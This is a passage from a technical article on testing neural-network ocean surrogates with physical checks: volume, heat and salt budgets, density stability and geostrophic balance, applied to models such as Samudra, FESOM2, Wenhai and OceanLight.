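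| Resting layer thickness | 0.5 m/s current, surface slope of 1 cm per km | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Stretch the layers with the surface |
| 16-bit storage | Current of 0.5 to 1 m/s | up to 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Store 32-bit numbers |
| Missing rain | 10 mm an hour | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Add it to Q |
| Missing river | 50 cubic metres per second into one cell | 5 × 10⁻³ | Add it to Q or skip the cell |

### Measuring the floor

The developer first tests the code by rerunning the reference model for a few days and saving, in double precision, the transports through the cell faces averaged over each interval between snapshots. With these transports, r should be zero to within rounding error. If it isn't, the code has a wrong sign, a wrong depth or area, or a missing source of water. A residual that follows the tide and is twice the change in stored water suggests a wrong sign.

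The next step is to process the same days in the same way as the training data, with the same interpolation, rounding and choice of snapshots, and run the same code again. The volume imbalance in this processed data is the floor. Applying one processing step at a time shows which contributes most to the imbalance, and that step may be easy to fix. For example, if most of the imbalance comes from using velocities at cell centres, a developer can save velocities at cell faces for the next surrogate.

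For operational use, the developer should calculate the floor over a long period that includes storms and keep its distribution for each cell or group of cells. Most of the errors in the table grow with the speed of the current, so the floor is higher at spring tides and in storms, and higher in narrow channels than in open water. A floor calculated from a few calm days would cause false alarms in the conditions for which people want a storm-surge forecast.

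The developer can run the same check on the surrogate and the reference model, using days kept out of training. *Surrogate Model for Shallow Water Equations Solvers with Deep Learning* (2021) makes this comparison for steady river flow around a bridge pier. It maps the water-balance error in every cell for the numerical solver and the neural network, along with the difference between the two. The network's errors were about as large as the solver's, though larger outside the area it was trained on. Because the flow was steady, the test did not cover changes in water level, which an ocean check must include.

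Xu and colleagues report how many of their surrogate's forecasts pass, but not the residual of the ROMS fields after the same interpolation and rounding. Their results therefore do not show how much of the residual comes from the surrogate and how much from the interpolation and rounding.

A residual below the floor isn't evidence of an unusually good forecast. In the turbulence simulations averaged over cell volumes, the models that removed divergence at every step had less divergence than the reference data. A surrogate that blurs small eddies can also have a residual below the floor, because small eddies cause much of the interpolation error.

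### Why 12-hour snapshots do not work

Xu and colleagues use two networks for a 12-day forecast. One predicts a snapshot every 12 hours, and the other starts from each snapshot and fills in the half-hourly states. The volume check can work on the half-hourly output but not the 12-hourly output.

The main tide has a period of 12.42 hours, so it almost completes a cycle in 12 hours. A 0.3 m tide changes the sea level by at most 6.4 cm between two snapshots 12 hours apart, an average rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ m/s, although the surface may have moved at up to 4 × 10⁻⁵ m/s in between. The currents in the two snapshots are also at nearly the same stage of the tide. If both snapshots fall in the middle of the flood, the average of their currents implies that the surface rose at its maximum rate for 12 hours, a total of 1.8 m. The flow term is then about 28 times too large and has the wrong sign.

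If the flow is saved only as a snapshot every 12 hours, even a perfect forecast would have a residual about as large as the whole tidal signal. Sampling every 12 hours also makes the tide look like a slow wave with a period of nearly 15 days, which someone could mistake for a real change in sea level. Saving the average transport over the 12 hours would fix the flow term. If that average isn't available, the developer should check only the half-hourly network.

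Comparing the two networks' predictions is another test, one that doesn't rely on physical laws. Each half-hourly run ends at the moment of the next 12-hourly snapshot, so the two networks predict the same state independently. If their predicted sea levels differ, at least one prediction is wrong.

### Wrong forecasts that pass

A surrogate that predicts a flat, motionless sea at every step has zero residual in every cell, but its sea level is wrong by up to 0.3 m. Xu and colleagues' surrogate has a larger residual, although its mean sea-level error is about 5 cm.

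A prediction of a still sea can fail the check only at the start and at the edges. If the known starting level is 0.2 m and the first prediction is zero, the first step has a residual of −1.1 × 10⁻⁴ m/s, and every later step has none. At the open boundary, the surrogate of Xu and colleagues receives the true sea level and currents for each future snapshot, so the inflow is known. If the tide raised the whole 800 square kilometres of the *CoastalBench* region at once, about 34,000 cubic metres of water would enter every second at the peak. Comparing the known inflow with the predicted change in the region's total volume reveals the error. Averaging the residual over all cells may hide this error because only the cells along the boundary fail, and a developer who skips those cells will miss it.

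A constant error in sea level cancels in a similar way. If a surrogate adds 0.5 m everywhere at the first step and keeps it, the residual at that step is 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ m/s. After that, the error is the same in ζ₀ and ζ₁, so it cancels in their difference, and it changes the flow term only slightly, through the depth of the water. A check that starts at the second step will therefore show almost no residual from this error.

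A slow drift is harder to detect because no single step stands out. If the surrogate adds 1 mm of water every half hour, the residual is 6 × 10⁻⁷ m/s, about 1% of the peak tidal rate and far below any realistic floor. After 12 days, or 576 steps, the sea is 0.58 m too high. Multiplying each signed residual by Δt and summing the products from the start gives the total unexplained rise in metres, which reveals the drift if the other errors in individual steps mostly cancel. This running total also has a floor, which the developer measures in the same way. Calculating the total for the whole region keeps its floor low, since the errors on the interior faces cancel.

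A misplaced eddy affects the residual even less, because its water moves in closed loops. Over a flat bottom, a surrogate can place an eddy 5 km from its true position and hardly change the residual, even though the currents are wrong by their full strength in both places.

A sloping bottom can expose a misplaced eddy. Volume conservation applies to the current times the depth, so an eddy's currents have to change as it moves into deeper or shallower water. If the surrogate moves the eddy without adjusting its currents, a current of 0.3 m/s across a bottom that deepens by 1 m per kilometre leaves a residual of 3 × 10⁻⁴ m/s. The check cannot detect the misplaced eddy if the surrogate adjusts the currents correctly, because the eddy then conserves volume.

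## Checking heat and salt budgets over long runs

If a climate surrogate warms the whole ocean by 0.001 °C a year with no physical cause, the error is far too small to notice on a map. But that warming would require about 0.5 watts per square metre (W/m²) over the entire sea surface, roughly half of what the real ocean has taken up in recent years. A heat budget over a long run is the best way to find such an error, because a steady error accumulates in the total while most other errors in the budget do not grow.

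### The global heat budget

The ocean's heat content H is a sum over all cells:

H = ρ₀ c_p Σ θ ΔV

Here θ is the temperature of a cell, ΔV is its volume, ρ₀ is a fixed density, and c_p is the heat that warms one kilogram of seawater by 1 °C. Yuan and colleagues use 1,035 kg per cubic metre and 3,850 joules per kilogram per degree. Nearly all heat enters or leaves through the surface, so over an interval Δt

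H(t₁) − H(t₀) = A Q̄ Δt

where A is the area of the ocean and Q̄ is the net downward heat flux, averaged over that area and over the interval. The residual in W/m² is

R = [H(t₁) − H(t₀)]/(A Δt) − Q̄

A positive R means that the ocean gained heat that had no source.

Oceanographers usually give heat content in zettajoules (1 ZJ is 10²¹ joules). The ocean covers about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ square metres and a year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so a heat flux of 1 W/m² into the whole ocean for a year adds 11.4 ZJ. Warming the whole ocean by 1 °C takes about 5,300 ZJ.

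An error of 1 ZJ in the starting heat content changes R by 0.09 W/m² over one year, but only 0.0015 W/m² over 60 years. A steady leak gives the same R for any run length. Starting and ending at the same time of year removes most of the seasonal cycle.

### What the files must contain

Samudra's files contain both sides of this equation, but small mismatches in the constants or cell volumes can still make the two sides disagree. The constants should be those of the reference model. TEOS-10, the current international standard for seawater, has a c_p of about 3,992, which gives 3.7% more heat for the same warming than the value Yuan and colleagues use. Yuan and colleagues' formula for cell volume gives every cell that contains water the full thickness of its layer, and the deepest layer runs from 5,500 to 6,750 m. A cell where the sea floor lies at 5,700 m therefore counts as 1,250 m of water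 instead of 200 m.

The flux has to include all the ways heat enters the ocean. Samudra's flux covers radiation, evaporation, direct exchange with the air, the heat carried by water that enters or leaves, and the heat released when ice crystals form in the sea. The ocean part of SamudrACE instead receives the flux above the sea ice, and some of that heat melts ice without warming the water. Melting 1,000 cubic kilometres of ice takes about 0.3 ZJ, so a user can work out how much heat went into melting from changes in the predicted ice cover and thickness.

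Duncan and colleagues found that the atmospheric energy budget of CM4, their reference model, failed to close by about 0.9 W/m² because they had not saved the frozen precipitation field. Snow that falls into the sea takes heat from the water as it melts, so an ocean heat budget built from the same files would also omit this heat loss.

The zero point of the temperature scale cancels in the difference H(t₁) − H(t₀) if the ocean's volume is constant, but not if the volume changes. For example, if the ocean gains 1 cm of water at 10 °C in a year and the check ignores the heat that this water carries, the residual is 0.013 W/m² with temperatures in degrees Celsius and 0.36 W/m² with temperatures in kelvin. Adding the missing term, with the same zero point on both sides of the budget, removes this residual on either scale.

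The heat budget includes a freshwater term even if the ocean's volume stays the same, because water evaporates mainly in warm regions and returns at other temperatures. If one metre of water a year returns 1 °C colder than it left, the ocean loses 0.13 W/m².

### The salt budget

The mass of salt M follows from the salinity S in grams per kilogram:

M = (ρ₀/1000) Σ S ΔV

M(t₁) − M(t₀) = A F̄ Δt

where F̄ is the average flux of salt into the ocean in kilograms per square metre per second. Apart from the exchange with sea ice, F̄ is close to zero in nature, so the total should hardly change. A drop of 0.001 g/kg in mean salinity means that 3.8 kg of salt has vanished from under every square metre of sea surface.

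Some models hold the volume of water fixed and represent rain by removing salt, an adjustment called a virtual salt flux. Rain changes M in those models, so the check must include the virtual flux. Others pull the surface salinity toward observed values, which adds or removes salt through a restoring flux. OM4, the model that Samudra imitates, does this, but Samudra's inputs include neither the restoring flux nor any freshwater flux. A user who wants to close Samudra's salt budget would have to take the restoring flux from OM4's output.

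### A budget check that found a fault in a numerical model

The clearest demonstration of these checks comes from a conventional model. In *FESOM2.8 in single precision*, Cheedela, Koldunov and colleagues (2026) converted FESOM2, a global ocean and sea-ice model on a triangular mesh, from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers to make it faster. They then simulated 1948 to 2007 with both versions, using the same recorded weather.

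In the 64-bit runs, the surface heat flux and the heat carried by fresh water accounted for the change in heat content to within 0.002 W/m², or about 1.4 ZJ over 60 years. The first 32-bit version ended with 129 ZJ less heat than the 64-bit one. Its mean ocean temperature was 0.024 °C lower, but its sea surface was slightly warmer, so surface temperature alone would have wrongly suggested that it held more heat.

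Altered surface fluxes accounted for about 123 ZJ of this deficit. The fluxes had responded to changes in the simulated ocean, including shifts in its fronts. The remaining 5.3 ZJ had no source or sink in the fluxes and is equivalent to about 0.008 W/m², four times the closure error of the 64-bit runs. Checking only the heat residual would therefore have found a small fault in a run whose heat content was badly wrong.

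The salt budget gave a much clearer signal. In the 32-bit version, salinity fell by 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ g/kg every year, a loss of about 170 billion tonnes of salt. The imbalance in the monthly surface freshwater flux was more than 10,000 times too small to explain this loss.

Cheedela and colleagues traced the loss with a series of 20-year runs, changing one possible cause in each. The drift barely changed when they computed the global sums in 64 bits, ran the sea-surface solver in 64 bits, or divided the mesh differently among the processors. This suggested that the loss came from the step that adds each small change to the stored salinity. Near a salinity of 35, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ apart, so adding less than half that amount leaves the stored value unchanged.

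Keeping the salinity itself in 64 bits did not fix the drift. It stayed about the same size but changed sign, which showed that the small changes were already biased before the model added them to the salinity. The fix that worked computes the changes and the layer thicknesses in 64 bits and carries the rounding error of each update into the next. Each time step takes at most 8% longer to compute. With this fix, the heat content stayed within 1.5 ZJ of the 64-bit run, while two 64-bit runs with slightly different starting temperatures differed by up to 1.0 ZJ.

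An intermediate attempt shows most clearly why the residual should be computed as well as the heat content. Storing salinity as its difference from 35 cut the heat deficit from 129 to 8.6 ZJ, but the remaining deficit understated the error, because 13.3 ZJ was disappearing inside the ocean while the surface supplied an extra 4.7 ZJ. The internal sink stood out from the control runs in the first year, whereas the difference in heat content did so only in the ninth.

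### How much drift conventional models have

A model can drift even when its budget closes. FESOM2's 64-bit run warmed by 0.077 °C in 60 years as it adjusted to its starting state, and the fluxes accounted for the heat gained, about 410 ZJ or 0.6 W/m². OM4 cooled strongly in its first 17 years for a similar reason, and Dheeshjith and colleagues left those years out of Samudra's training data. AWI-CM3, the coupled climate model that *HClimRep-Ocean* imitates, warms at the sea surface by 0.0026 °C a year and freshens by 0.00055 g/kg a year, even with constant greenhouse gases.

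Heat that the fluxes fail to explain can be much smaller than the drift. Cheedela and colleagues also ran four 60-year simulations with FESOM2 inside AWI-ESM3, a coupled climate model. The unexplained heat was 0.0002 W/m² in all four.

Comparing heat content was far less informative in those runs. Two simulations started from almost the same state came to differ by up to 54 ZJ because their weather diverged. An internal sink of 0.02 W/m² would remove about 14 ZJ in 60 years, which is too little to detect against that spread, but it would show up in the residual.

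These figures come from models at two research centres, not from a survey of ocean models. The table lists them in common units alongside two results for Samudra.

| Run | Length | What the number measures | W/m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| FESOM2, 64-bit | 60 years | Warming that the fluxes explain | 0.6 |
| FESOM2, 64-bit | 60 years | Unexplained heat | under 0.002 |
| FESOM2, first 32-bit version | 60 years | Total heat deficit against 64-bit | 0.19 |
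| FESOM2, first 32-bit version | 60 years | Unexplained part of that deficit | 0.008 |
| AWI-ESM3, coupled | 60 years | Unexplained heat | 0.0002 |
| Samudra, control run | 400 years | Drift with a net flux near zero | 0.003 or less |
| Samudra, test period | 8 years | Warming missing from the surrogate | about 0.1 to 0.2 |

### Samudra under steady and rising heat

In the eight-year test, Samudra received the surface heat flux that OM4 had produced. If both budgets closed, both oceans would gain the same heat, so a difference between their global trends violates the budget. OM4 warmed by about 0.001 °C a year, and Samudra's trends were 20% to 50% too small at most depths. Applied to the whole ocean, that shortfall is 1 to 3 ZJ a year, at least ten times the unexplained heat in FESOM2's first 32-bit version.

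Samudra looks much better in the control runs, which repeat ten years of forcing with almost no net heat flux. Over 400 years, the version that predicts temperature and salinity without currents drifted by 7 × 10⁻⁶ °C a year, and the version with currents drifted less. This is weak evidence of conservation, because a network that ignored the heat flux and always returned to the average state of its training data would also drift very little.

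A run with a changing flux can tell the two apart. Dheeshjith and colleagues took the version without currents and ran it for 100 years with a uniform extra heat flux that rose steadily, by 0.25, 0.5 or 1 W/m² per year according to the captions of their supporting figures. If the flux rises by a each year, the extra heat after t years is

ΔH = ½ a t² A

For a = 0.25 W/m² per year, the average extra flux over the first ten years is 1.25 W/m², so the ocean must gain 10 × 1.25 × 11.4 ≈ 142 ZJ, a mean warming of 0.027 °C. For the strongest forcing, the gain is about 570 ZJ, or 0.11 °C. Both gains are far larger than the 1 ZJ difference between FESOM2's two 64-bit runs.

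Samudra's heat content rose in the right regions, but by too little. A variant that also took the accumulated heat flux as input followed the recent warming more closely. In the 100-year runs, the variant's heat content at first hardly differed between forcings, although the budget requires a difference of about 430 ZJ between the strongest and weakest forcings after ten years. The stronger forcing later made the variant unstable.

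The instability counts less against the surrogate than the early insensitivity does. A flux that rises by 1 W/m² every year reaches 100 W/m² after a century and would warm the whole ocean by more than 10 °C, far outside the training data. The paper's main text omits "per year", so a reader could take the 0.25 W/m² as the total rise over the century. On that reading, the ocean would have to gain 142 ZJ in 100 years instead of ten, and the weak response would be much harder to separate from the surrogate's other errors.

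### The newer surrogates

Samudra 2 tracks the ocean's mean temperature much better than Samudra, but the headline scores leave out drift because Yuan and colleagues remove a straight-line trend from each series before comparing it with OM4. A surrogate that gained 10 ZJ every year with no physical source would get the same score as an otherwise identical one that gained nothing.

The score is R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a forecast no better than a constant. At one-degree resolution, Samudra 2 scored 0.87 for the top 700 m, −1.6 between 700 and 2,000 m, and −16 below that. The quarter-degree version scored about 0.01 in the middle layer and −10 in the deep one. Yuan and colleagues also report that the typical error at each point in the deep ocean is 0.0128 °C, or 0.0119 °C after removing the trend and average offset. These errors suggest a local drift or offset of about 0.005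 °C. If that had the same sign everywhere, it would amount to about 12 ZJ, but the published errors have no signs.

For SamudrACE, Duncan and colleagues state that neither the ocean nor the atmosphere component guarantees a closed energy budget. Over the 40-year test, the ocean's heat content stayed stable and did not drift from CM4's, and its northward heat transport was also close to CM4's. This is encouraging, but the test has the same weakness as Samudra's control run, because the simulated climate is pre-industrial and close to equilibrium. The atmosphere emulator also produces its own fluxes, so the ocean's heat content could legitimately differ from CM4's. A stricter test would compare the ocean's change in heat with the fluxes SamudrACE itself predicted, corrected for ice and snow.

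When the ocean component ran on its own with CM4's fluxes, its heat content had a larger bias than the coupled system's, and most of the excess was below 650 m. Because the fluxes were identical to CM4's, the bias must come from the network. Further training in coupled mode reduced it.

*HClimRep-Ocean* presents a surrogate whose heat budget cannot be closed. The surrogate receives the atmosphere's state only at the start and stops at a depth of 450 m, so the heat crossing its top and bottom is unknown. It can still be compared with the model it imitates. Near 150 m, it was colder than that model by 0.043 °C after 15 days and by 0.061 °C after 30, so the error was still growing.

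In the surrogate's only 180-day run, the average temperature profile looked the same as the reference on a plot spanning the full range of ocean temperatures. An offset of 0.05 °C would be invisible on such a plot, but over 180 days it is equivalent to a heat flux of about 6 W/m².

The surface layer was also too fresh by about 0.02 g/kg. If that layer is 50 m thick, either 3 cm of extra fresh water entered it or it lost 1 kg of salt per square metre. Sea level could help distinguish these, because extra fresh water would raise it.

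### Errors that cancel in the global total

A surrogate can have the right total amount of heat but put it in the wrong places. Samudra was too warm around 55°N and too cold at middle latitudes, and these errors offset each other in a global sum.

Warm and cold errors can cancel in one of Samudra's published scores. Dheeshjith and colleagues report a "mean absolute error" of 0.0057 °C for the version with currents, but their formula sums the signed errors over the whole ocean before taking the absolute value, which gives the error in the global mean temperature. When Yuan and colleagues measured the same surrogate point by point, its typical error in the top 700 m was about 0.2 °C.

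A budget for one basin can expose what the global sum hides. For the part of the ocean north of a given latitude, the heat that currents carry in across the boundary must be

T = ΔH/Δt − A Q̄

with all quantities taken over that region only. A user can calculate T this way and compare it with the transport computed from the predicted currents and temperatures at the boundary. Suppose a surrogate wrongly moves 20 ZJ into a region that covers a tenth of the ocean over eight years, and takes the same amount out of its neighbour. The global residual is zero. Within each region the error is about 2 W/m², and it corresponds to a spurious transport of 0.08 petawatts (10¹⁵ watts) between them.

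This calculation also shows the direction of a heat-transport error. If the surrogate conserves heat and has the same surface flux as OM4, a warm bias in the north and a cold bias to its south imply that it moved too much heat northward. Dheeshjith and colleagues interpret the pattern as too little northward transport, which would produce the opposite bias.

Basin budgets have a higher residual floor than the global one because five-day means omit the heat that faster motions carry, and smoothing blurs the currents near the boundary. These errors are larger when a long boundary crosses energetic regions, so the best choices are basins with narrow openings or latitude lines away from strong eddies. If more water enters the region than leaves it, T also depends on the zero point of the temperature scale. For a net inflow of a million cubic metres per second, shifting the zero point by 10 °C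 changes T by 0.04 petawatts. The check must therefore use the same zero point for T and the stored heat.

Layer budgets can detect errors that a basin total misses. Heat can reach the deep ocean only through the water above it, apart from a small amount that enters through the sea floor. Dividing the change in heat below a chosen depth by the area at that depth and by the elapsed time gives the vertical heat flux that the change requires. The current patterns that leaked into the original Samudra's deep temperatures also made the deep ocean's mean temperature fluctuate rapidly, unlike OM4's. If the water below 2,000 m warms by just 0.001 °C from one five-day mean to the next, it gains 2.6 ZJ, which requires a downward flux of about 20 W/m². A surrogate whose required flux repeatedly exceeds the normal range in the reference model's output is creating or destroying heat at depth, even if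 its global total is correct.

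## Checking density layering and geostrophic balance

Checking heat and volume budgets requires surface fluxes or average transports, which many forecasting surrogates do not save. Daily means of temperature, salinity, currents and sea level are enough for two other checks. One is whether denser water lies below lighter water, and the other is whether the surface currents fit the slope of the sea surface. The real ocean departs from both conditions to some extent, so a user needs to know how large a departure to expect in a correct forecast.

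### Measuring stable layering

The code first calculates density from the predicted temperature and salinity, using a standard formula called the equation of state. This should be potential density, the density the water would have at surface pressure, because the compression of deep water would otherwise make almost any column look stable.

For two neighbouring levels a distance Δz apart, the squared buoyancy frequency is

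N² = (g/ρ₀)(ρ_lower − ρ_upper)/Δz

where g is the acceleration of gravity and ρ₀ is a fixed density of about 1,025 kg per cubic metre. If N² is positive, water pushed downward is lighter than its new surroundings and floats back up. If N² is negative, it keeps sinking.

Zu and colleagues count water as strongly unstable when N² is −10⁻⁵ per second squared or lower. Their score is the volume of all such cells divided by the total volume of water. Over 10 m, the cutoff corresponds to a density drop of

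10⁻⁵ × 1,025 × 10 / 9.81 ≈ 0.01 kg per cubic metre

At 20 °C, the lower level reaches this cutoff if it is 0.04 °C warmer or 0.014 g/kg fresher than the upper one. Turbulence would normally remove such a layer quickly, because a small disturbance in it would grow almost threefold every five minutes.

A weaker instability in a daily mean may come only from data processing. Zu and colleagues attribute weak instabilities to interpolation errors. They chose the cutoff after examining daily means from a conventional numerical forecasting system in the same region.

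Averaging over time has a similar effect, because density is not a linear function of temperature and salinity. Suppose a front moves back and forth, so that a layer at about 20 °C is 3 °C warmer for half the day and saltier by just enough to keep its density constant. The density calculated from the layer's mean temperature and salinity is about 0.01 kg per cubic metre too high. If the water below has nearly the same density, the daily means will show an inversion that never existed.

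The cutoff limits a gradient, so the density drop it allows depends on the spacing of the levels. Many surrogates have levels about 2 m apart near the surface and 100 m apart at a depth of 600 m. Near the surface, a temperature error of 0.008 °C between two levels in uniform water triggers the check. At 600 m, where the water might be 8 °C, the lower level would have to be about 0.7 °C too warm, even if the correct temperatures were equal. The fixed tolerance of 0.03 kg per cubic metre for Argo floats is looser than this cutoff for spacings under 29 m and stricter for wider spacings.

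Most of the flagged water is therefore probably in the mixed layer, the nearly uniform water that wind and cooling stir at the top of the ocean. In the thermocline, N² is often 10⁻⁴ or more, so only a large error could reverse the layering.

Density layering has to be checked in individual water columns. *HClimRep-Ocean* reports that its surrogate preserves the mean stratification for 30 days, but the evidence consists of profiles averaged over the ocean's area, which can look stable even if some columns contain density inversions.

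### Calculating currents from the slope of the sea surface

The Earth's rotation deflects moving water to the right in the Northern Hemisphere and to the left in the Southern, an effect called the Coriolis force. ECCO's *Part 1*, a tutorial on geostrophic balance, starts from the full equations for horizontal motion, which also include acceleration, pressure and friction. It explains that pressure and the Coriolis force account for most of the flow in the global ocean. At the surface, the pressure force comes from the slope of the sea surface, so the balance gives the current directly:

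u_g = −(g/f) ∂ζ/∂y

v_g = (g/f) ∂ζ/∂x

Here u_g is the eastward current, v_g is the northward current, and x and y are distances east and north. The Coriolis parameter f equals 2Ω sin(latitude), where Ω is the Earth's rotation rate, 7.29 × 10⁻⁵ radians per second.

At 30°N, f equals Earth's rotation rate, 7.29 × 10⁻⁵ per second, because the sine of 30° is one half. If the sea surface rises by 0.1 m over 100 km toward the east, the slope is 10⁻⁶ and the current is 9.81 × 10⁻⁶ / (7.29 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.13 m/s toward the north. The same slope at 10°N gives 0.39 m/s. At the equator f is zero, so the formula is undefined.

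Small errors in sea level can produce large errors in the geostrophic current. If one cell is 1 cm too high and its neighbour 9 km away is correct, the false slope corresponds to a current of 0.15 m/s at 30°N.

Flows much smaller than the deformation radius, a length that depends on latitude and density layering, are less likely to be in geostrophic balance. Zu and colleagues therefore smooth the sea level and surface currents before comparing them, using a low-pass filter that removes structures with wavelengths shorter than twice this radius. The radius comes from a climatology of observed temperature and salinity, which is the only outside data the check needs.

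Each grid point also has a weight,

W = |f| / (|f| + |ω| + 10⁻⁶)

where ω is the relative vorticity, a measure of how fast the water spins locally. The score, or geostrophic imbalance, is the weighted root-mean-square difference between the forecast currents u and v and the geostrophic ones:

I = { Σ W[(u − u_g)² + (v − v_g)²] / Σ W }^½

An imbalance of 0.1 m/s means that the forecast currents typically differ by 10 cm/s from the currents that the forecast sea level implies.

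The weight W is meant to reduce the influence of low latitudes, but its effect is small. With a vorticity of 10⁻⁵ per second, W is 0.87 at 30°N and 0.70 at 10°N. The same slope error contributes about eight times as much to the squared imbalance at 10°N as at 30°N without the weight, and about seven times as much with it. At 1°N, the weighted contribution would still be more than 100 times as large as at 30°N. A global check should therefore leave out a band around the equator.

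### Why correct currents are not exactly geostrophic

Wind drags the surface water along, and this current does not depend on the slope of the sea surface. Demol, Ponte and colleagues, in *Diagnosis of Ocean Near-Surface Horizontal Momentum Balance from pre-SWOT altimetric data*, use a formula in which the wind-driven current at a depth of 15 m, in metres per second, is 0.25 times the wind stress in newtons per square metre. A moderate wind, with a stress of 0.1 newtons per square metre, gives a current of 2.5 cm/s. The current is usually stronger closer to the surface. Wind systems are hundreds of kilometres wide, so the spatial filter does not remove their effect.

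Demol and colleagues estimated how much forces outside the geostrophic balance matter in the real ocean. They used wind data and matched drifting buoys with nearby satellite measurements of sea level at about 239,000 places and times between 2010 and 2020. Such forces accounted for about one third of the variance in the part of the signal that balanced. The measurements were nearly instantaneous, so they include fast motions such as internal tides, which are tidal waves that travel along density layers. Daily averaging removes most of these motions, so the share should be smaller in a surrogate's daily-mean output.

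Some fast motions survive daily averaging at low latitudes. After a gust, surface water moves in circles, each taking about 24 hours at 30°N and 69 hours at 10°N. A daily mean removes almost all of this current at 30°N but retains about 80% of it at 10°N. It retains only about 3% of the main tide at any latitude.

Water in an eddy also needs a force to keep it turning, which the geostrophic formula leaves out. For a 0.5 m/s current 50 km from the centre of an eddy at 30°N, the formula is wrong by about 0.07 m/s even when the sea level is exact.

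Some of these departures are predictable. *From Sea Surface Height to Velocity* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a neural network estimated surface currents from sea level, wind stress, surface temperature and salinity in a numerical model's output. Over most of the global ocean, the network's errors were smaller than those from adding a wind-driven current to the geostrophic one. A good surrogate should reproduce such departures, so its geostrophic imbalance should not be zero.

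### Three surrogates in the northwestern Pacific

Zu and colleagues applied both checks to Wenhai, Skyocean and ST-base in the region 10–35°N, 121–150°E. Each surrogate started a seven-day forecast every day from 1 January to 30 April 2026, 120 forecasts in total. The density check covered the top 644 m, the depth range that all three surrogates predict.

| Surrogate | Strongly unstable share of the water volume | Geostrophic imbalance (m/s) |
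|---|---|---|
| Wenhai | Rose from about 0.5% on day 1 to 2.7% on day 7 | About 0.10 throughout |
| Skyocean | Between 1.0% and 1.5% throughout | Fell from about 0.176 on day 1 to 0.138 on day 7 |
| ST-base | Fell from about 3.3% to 2.6% | Between 0.107 and 0.118 |

One percent of the volume amounts to a layer about 6 m thick in water deeper than 644 m. By day 7, the unstable water in Wenhai's forecasts amounted to a layer about 17 m thick. Wenhai predicts each day's change and adds it to the previous state, so small errors in temperature and salinity can accumulate.

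The two checks ranked the surrogates differently. Wenhai had the smallest geostrophic imbalance, but its unstable volume grew fivefold in a week. Skyocean's layering was steady, but its currents matched its sea level worst. The ordinary errors did not predict these results, as ST-base's temperature error grew fastest with lead time while its unstable volume shrank.

Skyocean also had the smallest error in sea level when Zu and colleagues compared the forecasts with along-track satellite measurements. They suggest this is partly because Skyocean uses maps from the same family of satellite data for training and as input. The errors in the currents at 15 m hardly differed between the three forecasts, at 0.21 to 0.235 m/s for each component. The imbalance therefore revealed a problem with Skyocean that the errors in sea level and currents did not.

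The data sources may explain part of the problem. Skyocean was trained on sea level from satellite maps and currents from GLORYS, a reanalysis that combines a numerical model with observations. Wenhai was trained on both from GLORYS, where the numerical model links the two. Skyocean also predicts only the departure of sea level from its long-term mean, so Zu and colleagues had to add a mean surface from a separate product before they could calculate the slope. Any mismatch between that surface and Skyocean's currents would add to the imbalance even if the network were perfect. But a fixed mismatch can't explain why the imbalance fell by a fifth during the week, so something in the forecasts must also have changed.

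These scores are hard to interpret because Zu and colleagues do not report the unstable volume or imbalance of the numerical forecasting system, which they used only to choose the cutoff for N². Wenhai's imbalance of 0.10 m/s may be a real fault, or it may mostly be the wind-driven and curved flow that a correct forecast should contain. Running the same code on the GLORYS fields would give a baseline for both checks with little effort.

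Zu and colleagues list other limits. The imbalance depends on the choice of deformation radius, filter scale and weights, and they have not yet measured how much. They tested only three systems, in one region, over four months and for lead times up to seven days. Those months were in winter and spring, when the region's mixed layer is deep, so the unstable volume might differ in summer.

### Consistency with itself and agreement with a reference

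A developer can also calculate geostrophic currents from the forecast sea level and compare them with geostrophic currents from a reference. This comparison gives the derived-variable error, which involves the same formula as the imbalance but does not use the forecast's own currents.

If a surrogate puts an eddy in the wrong place but the eddy's currents still match its sea level, the derived-variable error is large and the imbalance barely changes. If the sea level is perfect but the currents are badly wrong, the derived-variable error is zero and the imbalance is large.

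*OceanBench*, by El Aouni, Gaudel and colleagues, is a benchmark for global forecasting surrogates that measures errors in quantities derived from their forecasts. For each week of 2024, it starts ten-day forecasts from the same ocean state. It calculates geostrophic currents and mixed-layer depth from each forecast and compares them with those from GLORYS12 or from the analysis of the numerical system GLO12. It defines mixed-layer depth as the shallowest depth at which the water is denser than the surface water by a set amount, such as 0.03 kg per cubic metre.

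*OceanBench* includes a numerical model's scores, because its baseline is GLO12's own forecasts. This baseline has an advantage when the reference is GLO12's analysis, as in the *Njord* evaluation. *Njord* uses the same benchmark to report that its surrogate predicts surface geostrophic currents skilfully. Those currents are derived from the surrogate's sea level, so the result does not show whether the surrogate's own current predictions agree with that sea level.

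Wenhai ranked lowest among the neural networks on most *OceanBench* measures, yet it had the smallest imbalance in the northwestern Pacific. These results do not conflict, because the tests compared Wenhai with different surrogates in different regions and years, and Zu and colleagues used a version of Wenhai tuned for operational forecasting. A surrogate can also be far from the reference and still be internally consistent.

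Derived variables can also reveal noise that is hard to see in the original fields. *GLONET* (El Aouni, Gaudel and colleagues, 2024) compares the surrogate of the same name with XiHe, another global network. XiHe's sea level looked normal on a map, but the geostrophic currents calculated from it were visibly noisy. Its mixed-layer depth showed stripes along lines of latitude and longitude, caused by errors in temperature and salinity. An N² check on each column might have caught the same errors without reference data.

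The GLONET study also tests internal consistency, this time including a numerical model, GLO12. El Aouni and colleagues moved virtual particles for ten days, once with the full forecast currents and once with the geostrophic currents from the same forecast. The distance between the two paths measures how well the currents fit the sea level. It stayed comparatively small for GLONET and GLO12 but grew rapidly for XiHe.

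GLO12's result provides a baseline, which the northwestern Pacific comparison lacks. The baseline is above zero because a steady wind-driven current of 5 cm/s would carry a particle 43 km in ten days. GLONET's result is similar to GLO12's, so its currents probably fit its sea level about as well as a numerical model's do, at least for the regions and the seven months of 2024 tested.

### How smoothing can improve the score

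*OceanLight* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a quarter-degree global surrogate and compares its surface currents with the geostrophic currents calculated from its predicted sea level, at lead times from one to ten days. The paper does the same for GLONET and for an ocean version of GraphCast, a network originally designed for weather forecasting. OceanLight had the smallest root-mean-square difference and the highest correlations, and its advantage was clearest in the north–south current.

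Wu and colleagues say that OceanLight matches numerical simulations in geostrophic consistency, but their comparison includes only the three networks. They describe no filter and no special treatment of the equator, so small-scale noise and low latitudes may strongly influence the scores. The ranking is evidence that OceanLight's currents fit its sea level better than GLONET's do, but it doesn't show whether the fit is too loose or too close.

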